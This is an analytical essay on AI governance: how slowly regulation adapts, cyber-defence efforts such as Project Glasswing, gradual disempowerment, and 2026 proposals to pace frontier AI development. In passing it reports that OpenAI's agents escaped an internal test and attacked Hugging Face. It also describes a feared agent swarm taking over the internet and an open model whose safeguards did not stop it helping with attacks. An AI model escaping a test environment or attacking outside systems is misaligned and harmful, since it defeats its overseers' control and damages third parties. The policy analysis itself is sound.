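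Deciding to make a change seems to take longer. According to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the text in July 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. A study for the Commission's research service by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also proposed regular reviews. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as singling out the most advanced models, which suggests the threshold would rise, though it also mentions adding further thresholds.

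The Act has no formula for updating the threshold automatically. Such a formula could avoid the wait for a decision, but companies often keep the size of their largest training runs secret. If the threshold depended on the largest run, one company could also change its competitors' legal duties by training a bigger model.

An outdated threshold also matters less because exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users. A company above the threshold can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. These provisions can correct mistakes one model at a time, provided that the Commission notices the model.

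### Ways to shorten the delay

Delegated acts are one of several legal devices that let rules change faster. Each has a cost:

| Device | What becomes faster | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated rules | Officials can change details without a new statute | Elected legislators examine the changes less closely |
| Technical standards | Experts can update methods and tests | Companies with the most experts have the most influence |
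| Sunset clauses | Outdated rules expire unless lawmakers renew them | Useful protections may expire too, and companies can't plan far ahead |
| Licensing | Protection doesn't have to wait for evidence of harm | Slow approval delays useful products and favours large companies |
| Audits | Auditors can change their tests as models change | Companies often choose and pay their own auditors |
| Liability | Courts can apply existing principles to a new kind of harm | Nobody knows exactly what the law requires until a court rules |
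| General duties of care | Required precautions improve with the technology | Companies can't be sure that they have done enough |

Governments can make rules quickly without a legislative vote, but they can undo them just as quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. It needed no vote in Congress, and his successor revoked it in January 2025.

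The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to standards written by specialists. This was supposed to make the requirements easier to keep up to date, but the specialists took longer than planned, which delayed the requirements.

Sunset clauses work only if legislators take renewal seriously. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set some surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then kept extending them until 2020. The European Commission's power to amend the AI Act lasts five years but renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal preserves the Commission's ability to act quickly but makes the review weaker.

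Without licensing, the public goes unprotected until the regulator acts, so requiring a licence means that a slow decision keeps the product off the market instead. If approval took ten months, the best ECI score would rise by nearly 12 points while a developer waited. A licence to sell a model also does nothing about risks inside the laboratory, so a government worried about those would have to license training or internal use as well.

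Audits are more flexible, because a statute can require an independent examination without listing the tests. But an auditor who depends on a company for business may be reluctant to criticise it. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave their mortgage securities top ratings.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even before detailed rules exist. A revised EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The need to prove fault had earlier defeated many injured factory workers. But a claim can still take years, and the threat of one has less effect on a company that couldn't pay for the damage.

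The new EU ban on sexual images includes something close to a general duty of care. A system that wasn't designed to make such images can still be illegal if it foreseeably makes them and its developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and work well enough in practice. Developers therefore have to improve their safeguards as better ones appear, even if the law isn't amended, but they are less certain what a court would accept.

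### When old law is enough

A common reply to the pacing problem is that much of the law needs no update, because it prohibits harmful conduct whatever the technology. Employment discrimination, for example, was illegal in Illinois before the state's law mentioned AI. The Illinois amendment clarified how the existing rule applies to software and required employers who use it to tell their workers.

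Existing law can also work quickly, because regulators can apply it to a new technology without waiting for a legislature to act. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 EU regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, gave users more information and control, and restored access about a month later.

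Courts can adapt old statutes too, but their rulings may conflict. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled two days apart on whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted books without permission. Both companies won on that question, but one judge compared training to a person learning to write, while the other thought training would be illegal in many cases because it could flood the market with competing works. The courts moved quickly, with one ruling coming only ten months after the case was filed, but the rule remained unclear.

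General laws work best when someone can identify a harm, a victim and a person responsible. They are less useful for preventing a disaster that must not happen even once, and they can't create a safety inspectorate or make companies report their internal test results.

New laws can also rely on definitions that don't clearly cover what happens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some legal experts think it doesn't cover the attack, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a European Commission official says the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission asked OpenAI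 and Anthropic for information that autumn, but had not found an infringement. Whether the Act covers such escapes will remain disputed unless a court settles the question or lawmakers amend the Act.

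## Whether public decisions and defences can be made faster

If AI progress speeds up, more disputes like the one over escaped agents will arise before courts or lawmakers can settle them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how many issues could need attention at once.

### A century in a decade

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happen within ten years, starting in 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably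 have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. They would have as little time to adjust as if technology kept its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same history would happen sooner.

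MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this because human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year, while they estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year (2.5× from more chips and 10× from cheaper inference). If the two were equal one year, their total would be 13 times as large the next. Human effort alone would take about 65 years to grow that much. The 10× figure looks high, since *The Price of Progress* estimates about 3× a year, but even at 3× the total would more than quadruple in a year.

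Progress rises less than proportionally with effort, because chips and experiments are limited and only some work can be done in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields such as drug development. A century of progress in a decade therefore seems a bold forecast, but even a much smaller acceleration could make decisions pile up.

Within a few years, governments might have to decide who may control the most capable AI systems, how to contain new weapons, whether some AI systems deserve legal rights, and who owns resources in space. Their early choices could be very hard to reverse.

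MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems can be left to a later, wiser AI, but not those that arise before such an AI exists. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then also control any better system that came later.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the benefits to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

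### Work and waiting

How much AI can speed up a decision depends on how much of the time goes on work that AI can do, and how much on waiting, perhaps for a hearing or for evidence of how a rule works in practice. If AI makes the work *s* times as fast:

new time = work ÷ s + waiting

The durations in this table are invented, but they show how the balance matters:

| Process | Work | Waiting | Total now | Total with work 10× faster | Largest technical speed-up it could match |
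|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software flaw | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 1.2 months | 3× |
| Writing a detailed regulation | 18 months | 12 months | 30 months | 13.8 months | 2.5× |
| Changing a policy through an election | 3 months | 24 months | 27 months | 24.3 months | 1.1× |

If technology moves twice as fast, a process has to take half as long to stay equally far behind. It can't take less than its waiting time, so the last column divides the current total by the waiting time to give the largest speedup in technology the process could match. With enough AI help, the regulator could keep up with a doubling in the pace of technology, but not with a tripling.

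Governments can shorten some delays in public decisions. A 60-day public consultation gives small organisations time to read a long draft, and they might need only 20 days if AI could reliably explain it to them. Other delays are useful in themselves, because voters judge a policy partly by living under it and officials earn trust by behaving well over a long period. A simulation can predict some effects of a rule, but people still have to check whether its predictions were right. Much of the adjustment after the China shock came through generational change, which can hardly be sped up.

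### Is democracy too slow?

Long before today's AI, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argued in *Social Acceleration* (2005) that democratic politics falls behind when the economy speeds up. Deliberation takes time, and it takes longer as societies become more diverse and people share fewer assumptions. As a result, politicians end up reacting to changes that markets and engineers have already made.

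In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political scientist William Scheuerman pointed out that constitutions are designed for institutions that work at different speeds. Legislatures deliberate about general rules for the future, courts examine past events, and the executive deals with emergencies. When everything seems urgent, power moves to the executive.

Critics reply that slow politics isn't necessarily more democratic. The political theorist William Connolly argued that a faster pace can unsettle old hierarchies and give excluded groups an opening, while nostalgia for a slower world can feed nationalism. Legislatures can also act quickly when they want to. In March 1933 the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day, after 40 minutes of debate in the House.

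That example also supports Scheuerman, though, because Congress was approving a bill that the executive had written. Connolly's point is a good reason not to treat every delay as valuable, but it doesn't explain how a legislature could examine many complicated bills quickly. AI could help legislators do this if their tools were as good as the executive's.

### How long defenders have

Public deliberation matters less for defence against misuse, because most people agree on the aim. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for long, because they would have to monitor smaller and smaller developers as the ability became cheaper to build. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades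 of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though those weapons depend on a scarce physical material.

Toner therefore wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier ability becomes widely available, to prepare for its misuse. Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer. Researchers can also lengthen it by detecting dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with tasks related to biological weapons.

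Suppose an ability becomes widely available once repeating it takes a hundredth of the original computation. If that computation falls by a factor of *g* each year, defenders have ln 100 ÷ ln g years. The last column is a rough judgement about what they could finish in that time, drawing partly on Toner's examples. Each row also includes the defences in the rows below it:

| Yearly fall in computation | Time available | Time with a year's warning | Defences that could be ready |
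|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | A major new law with people to enforce it, and replacement of some vulnerable equipment |
| 10× | 2 years | 3 years | A narrower law, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and training for operators of power and water systems |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | Repairs to known software flaws, stockpiles of protective masks, and recovery plans |

A year's warning adds about a quarter to the time available at 3×, but nearly doubles it at 60×. Forecasting is therefore most useful when progress is fast, though it is probably also hardest then.

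The real buffer can be much shorter because some companies publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open models with earlier private ones. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best private models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a private model from seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

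Even if the computation needed for an ability falls 60-fold a year, it falls only 4- to 11-fold in four to seven months. Open-model developers therefore didn't have to wait for a hundredfold drop.

AISI measured only hacking ability, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. The gap may also be wider for the newest abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later British and American test in which Kimi K3, an open model stronger than GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping.

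### Ways to limit the harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort defences by where they interrupt the path from a dangerous ability to its final damage. They use the example of a criminal who has AI write convincing emails to trick a company's staff into revealing passwords:

| Type of measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or less attractive | Keep staff names and addresses private |
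| Defence | Stops the attempt from succeeding | Train staff and require a second person's approval for access to sensitive files |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after it succeeds | Plant false documents among the real ones |

Some remedies can be especially useful when progress is fast, because they work even if nobody predicted the attack. A hospital's backup generator, for example, helps whether a hacker or a storm cut the power.

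Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking the results. AI could speed up the first two tasks considerably, but putting a response into practice depends more on money, institutions and public agreement. Britain and other countries, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known, so a lack of analysis explains little of the delay.

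### A test in cyber defence

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before.

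Some defenders also made repairs quickly. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that one new version of Firefox fixed all 271 flaws the AI model had found. Mozilla's Bobby Holley thinks the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

Mozilla has paid engineers, but many open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, rely on a few volunteers. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives the count that Anthropic was publishing in June, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

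| Date | Flaws reported | Known repairs | Share repaired | Not known to be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some projects make repairs without announcing them, so the true number of repairs is probably higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 as fixed.

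AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to check and fix them. OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about a tenth of the past year's vulnerability reports led to a published vulnerability. The others also took up experts' time, because it can be harder to prove that a flaw is harmless than to confirm that it's dangerous.

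A finished software repair protects nobody until people install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Tuskira that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working repair in a business, including the two to six weeks that testing commonly takes. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A business that needs five months to get a repair working would still be exposed if an open model as capable as Mythos Preview appeared after four.

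The organised response was fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists at least five new industry projects announced within two months, and in July the American government launched a programme to coordinate repairs. Companies repairing their own code used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Garrity also says that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws Glasswing found, so the backlog hasn't yet caused the disaster some people feared.

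Software repair should be one of the easiest kinds of adjustment to speed up, because an AI system could in principle do most of the work. Better models may also do more of the checking. But seven months of Glasswing suggest that making one stage ten times as fast can leave the whole process only slightly faster. I expect a smaller speedup where more of the time is spent waiting, as in most public decisions.

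### Who gets the help, and whether to trust it

Faster adjustment also requires the right people to have access to the tools. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend fixing this early, because buying secure systems and training staff takes time. If only a few companies or officials have the best advice, others will find it hard to hold them to account.

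The other side in a dispute will also use AI. A ministry might use it to read public comments, while lobbyists use it to write thousands more. The Linux operating system has already had a similar problem. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, complained in May that the private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

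Officials would also need to know when to rely on AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could earn trust by making forecasts that people can later check. This works well when forecasts can be checked within weeks. But if a minister wants to know how a law will affect employment in five years, a track record on such questions would take five years to build, and by then newer models would have replaced the one that made the forecasts.

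A second AI system can check the advice sooner, though it may make the same mistakes. If two systems each miss a serious error 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 0.25 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the rate is still 5 per cent. Using systems from different companies should help, but companies often train on similar data, so the real rate is probably between the two.

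### Institutions that keep pace without people

Governments could avoid most of these delays by letting AI make the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could then work better in many ways but stop answering to people.

The argument is that people influence a state explicitly, such as by voting, and also because the state needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order. If AI fills these roles, the state loses much of its practical reason to serve its citizens.

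Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Crime might fall, public services might improve and elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Citizens would then find it hard to challenge a decision, because the reasoning might be too complicated to review without more AI.

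Competition makes it hard to keep human review, because a government or company that insists on it will be slower than one that doesn't, and the disadvantage grows as technology speeds up. In a small example of this, the company with the "2x mandate" kept up with AI-written code by letting more of it skip human review.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. There is also reason to doubt that governments serve only the people they need. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and rarely serve in armies, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But human officials run both Norway and the pension systems, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what would happen without those officials. Nobody has observed a state run mostly by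 AI, so their argument rests largely on comparisons. I find it convincing as a warning about incentives, but much less convincing as a forecast.

### What counts as a real adjustment

An institution may decide quickly and competently without giving people any control. A public decision should therefore also meet conditions of effect, understanding and consent.

People's views affect a decision if it would have been different had they wanted something else. An AI system might summarise 50,000 comments on a draft regulation in an hour, but this achieves little if officials have already decided what to do. Understanding a decision requires that someone outside the institution can follow the reasons for it well enough to object. AI could help a great deal by explaining a long bill in plain language to anyone who asks. Consent requires that people, or representatives they can remove, have a real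 chance to refuse.

Some decisions need more public understanding and consent than others. A bank needs to consult hardly anyone before it repairs its software. Voters can reverse a tax change after the next election, so their consent can partly come later. But a decision to grant AI systems legal rights, or to give one group lasting control over the most powerful models, may be impossible to undo, so people need to understand and accept it before it takes effect.

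Legislatures could therefore use AI to speed up reversible decisions and spend their own time on irreversible ones. They could also start the slow parts of the process early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a measurable trigger for special measures, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, which is a different measure but suggests that now is a good time to debate a trigger.

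Someone independent would need to measure whether a trigger had been reached, because companies might otherwise delay admitting it. And legislators can prepare only for problems they can foresee. In 1925, thirteen years before the discovery of nuclear fission, no parliament could have debated who should control the atomic bomb.

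## Slowing the technology to give society time

People may never learn, vote or gather evidence much faster than they do now, so the other way to help them keep up is to slow AI down. In 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

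### What could be slowed

| What slows down | Example | Who gains time | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of more capable models | A cap on training computation | Legislators, voters and safety researchers | Use of existing models |
| Automated research | A wait before a new model helps build the next one | People studying the new model | Research by people and older models |
| Release | Access for defenders first | People who repair software or prepare for misuse | Use inside the company |
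| Deployment | A tax on automation | Workers and employers | Progress at the frontier |

Delaying a model's release gives organizations such as hospitals time to repair their software, but its developer can still use the model in the meantime to build a better one. A tax on automation helps workers such as payroll clerks, but it does not address the risk of AI agents escaping from a test.

Some measures would also take years to work. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream idea among Democrats in the House of Representatives. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, so a ban that spared projects already under construction would have little effect on the biggest training runs in its first few years.

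The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that businesses could benefit from slower development of frontier AI. It cites research that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours in August 2025, so firms could use the time to reorganise around the models they already have. That is plausible, but firms that catch up with existing models will also change their employees' jobs sooner, which makes slowing frontier development an unreliable way to protect workers.

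### From an open letter to a delayed model

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, so they weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

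Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. No formal agreement required anyone else to do the same. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions two plans that might have had a similar effect: the White House wanted to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

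Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for going further. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could, he fears, take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
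- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators at OpenAI too, while Elon Musk said Amodei was right. The second step may violate competition law, so Amodei suggests that the government issue waivers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

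Governments did much less. In late September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The White House also announced further talks with China and a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits the pace of development. Trump has cited competition with China to argue for lighter rules and warned that strict ones could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

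In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could work on safety. By late November, it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November both companies published plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. If a model was much better than its predecessors, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successors. Regulators could also block training or deployment if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

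Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Their plan differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's essay relies on an agreement among laboratories and doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

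Without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also now keeps new frontier models out of research on future models for 14 days. Gangwar (2026) asks in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any other company will follow. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

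Other politicians want much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

### How a waiting period works

The wait before a new model joins research directly slows the feedback loop, and it has the most effect when progress is fastest. If a laboratory produces a better research model every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by about half. If automation cut the cycle to one month, the same waits would lengthen it by 47 and 300 per cent.

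The wait also sets a minimum generation time, which by Toby Ord's argument is enough to prevent growth towards infinity. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations a year could build on one another.

These figures hold only if nothing useful happens during the wait. But people and older models would carry on with the research, so the real delay would be shorter. A company might also avoid the rule by improving one model in many small steps, none of them large enough to count as a new model.

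### How much slower is an extra year?

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to work on alignment. We can calculate how much progress would have to slow to provide that time. If a critical ability is *T* years away at the present pace, adding *d* years requires:

new pace = present pace × T ÷ (T + d)

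| Time left at the present pace | Cut in pace for one extra year | Cut in pace for two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 80% |
| 1 year | 50% | 67% |
| 3 years | 25% | 40% |

If the critical level is the swarm that Amodei fears could arrive within 6 to 12 months, he needs to slow progress by between half and four fifths. At the recent rate, Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 ECI points of progress, and less for the industry if other companies continue at their current pace.

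Halving ECI growth would return it to roughly its rate before April 2024, which few people considered slow. On the earlier forecast, holding the largest training runs at their present size would cut growth by 59 per cent, from 14 points a year to 5.8. But that assumes efficiency keeps rising 3× a year, and automated research could make it rise faster.

### What fits into the year

Extra time helps a process only if it would otherwise have finished too late and can now finish in time. Suppose a dangerous ability is due in 18 months and a one-year delay moves it to 30. The durations below come from earlier sections, except that the safety tests use the longer of Amodei's waiting periods, on the assumption that one round of study takes that long:

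| Process | Time needed | Done in 18 months? | Done in 30 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of safety tests | 3 months | Yes, six rounds | Yes, ten rounds |
| A law like California's | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| A law like New York's | 22 months | No | Yes |
| A law like Illinois's | 34 months | No | No |
| A one-year retraining course, until it has paid for itself | 52 months | No | No |
| The EU AI Act, from draft to full effect | 87 months | No | No |

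The extra year gives New York's law time it would otherwise lack and allows four more rounds of tests. It does little for the worker, although her job may last longer than 30 months if her employer is slow to adopt AI. It barely helps adjustment that depends on a new generation entering the workforce.

### The jump at the end

Chips and ideas can accumulate while training stops, so the first model after a pause may be much better than the last one before it. Using the same assumptions as the earlier forecast (5× a year from computation, 3× from efficiency and 5.3 ECI points per e-fold), a one-year halt in training frontier models would have these results:

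| What else stops during the year | ECI jump when training resumes | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 points | None |
| Research on algorithms | 8.5 points | 5 months |
| Growth in computation | 5.8 points | 7 months |
| Both | None | 12 months |

In the first row, an ability that would have appeared after six months appears after twelve, but one that was two years away still appears after two years. Society sees little change for a year and then a year's worth at once, which could be worse than steady progress for people who adjust gradually.

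The first row probably exaggerates the jump, because researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them in large training runs, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them. Still, a pause that covers only training is a poor way to gain lasting time. A steady limit on computation avoids most of the problem, which is a good reason to prefer pacing to stopping and starting.

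### Rivals who carry on

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to competitors. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff, wrote that his former colleagues feel trapped, because if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but still race if it expects the others to. To address this, Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that when a model fails a safety test, its developer pauses, the other developers are told and pause related work, and all of them resume only once they have adequate precautions.

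If only one country slows down, another could overtake it. If a rival is seven months behind and keeps its pace while the leader stands still for a year, the rival catches up after seven months and finishes five months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption that China would keep its pace. It estimates that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American lead. Followers can distill the leader's models, copy its methods, and buy the same training data later for less. If American models stopped improving, Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to follow, and they have only about a sixteenth as much computing power as American laboratories.

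During a one-year halt, the computation needed to match the best American model might fall by a factor of 3 to 60. At Scher's median of 16, a rival with a sixteenth of the computation could roughly match that model by the end of the year, but surpassing it would be much harder.

ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American computation or automated research would shrink the US lead over China but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back releases might preserve the lead. These policies are much milder than a complete halt, and the estimate of how much China gains by following the US rests on little evidence. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and making distillation harder. These measures might also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

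### Lives, power and wasted time

Slowing AI could also lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI would lead to treatments that prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, getting the treatments a year later would result in 3 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by roughly 0.04 percentage points to save as many people on average.

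That loss is small to anyone who thinks the danger is several per cent and that a year of safety work would remove a noticeable part of it. But a delay that raised the danger by the same 0.04 points, perhaps by letting a careless developer take the lead, would double the loss. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether slowing down makes a disaster less likely, and much less about how valuable the treatments are. The loss is also smaller if medicine is short of capacity for clinical trials rather than ideas to test.

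Slowing AI also requires someone with the power to stop a company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that if only companies with many lawyers can follow the rules, the rules will protect the companies that helped write them. Delaying releases would add to the problem by letting a company keep its best model to itself for longer. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace, but OpenAI's later proposal for an agreement among laboratories gives the public no obvious way to refuse. However, an unrestrained race could also leave one company far ahead of everyone else, including its government. Limiting the rules to the largest developers helps small companies but doesn't settle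 who oversees the regulator.

Finally, people may waste the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. A year isn't long for institutions that slow, and their members may treat a distant danger as less urgent. Anthropic has at least moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work during its delay, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Both November proposals try to prevent waste by making progress depend on safeguards instead of a date, but companies might then meet the conditions only on paper. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily game the required risk reports and that audits may have no real force.

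### Checking who is training what

A slowdown among rivals can last only if they can check on one another. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and compare a data centre's power use with its declared work. A waiting period before a new model is used for automated research is much harder to check from outside, because the same chips run whether the new model or an old one writes the code.

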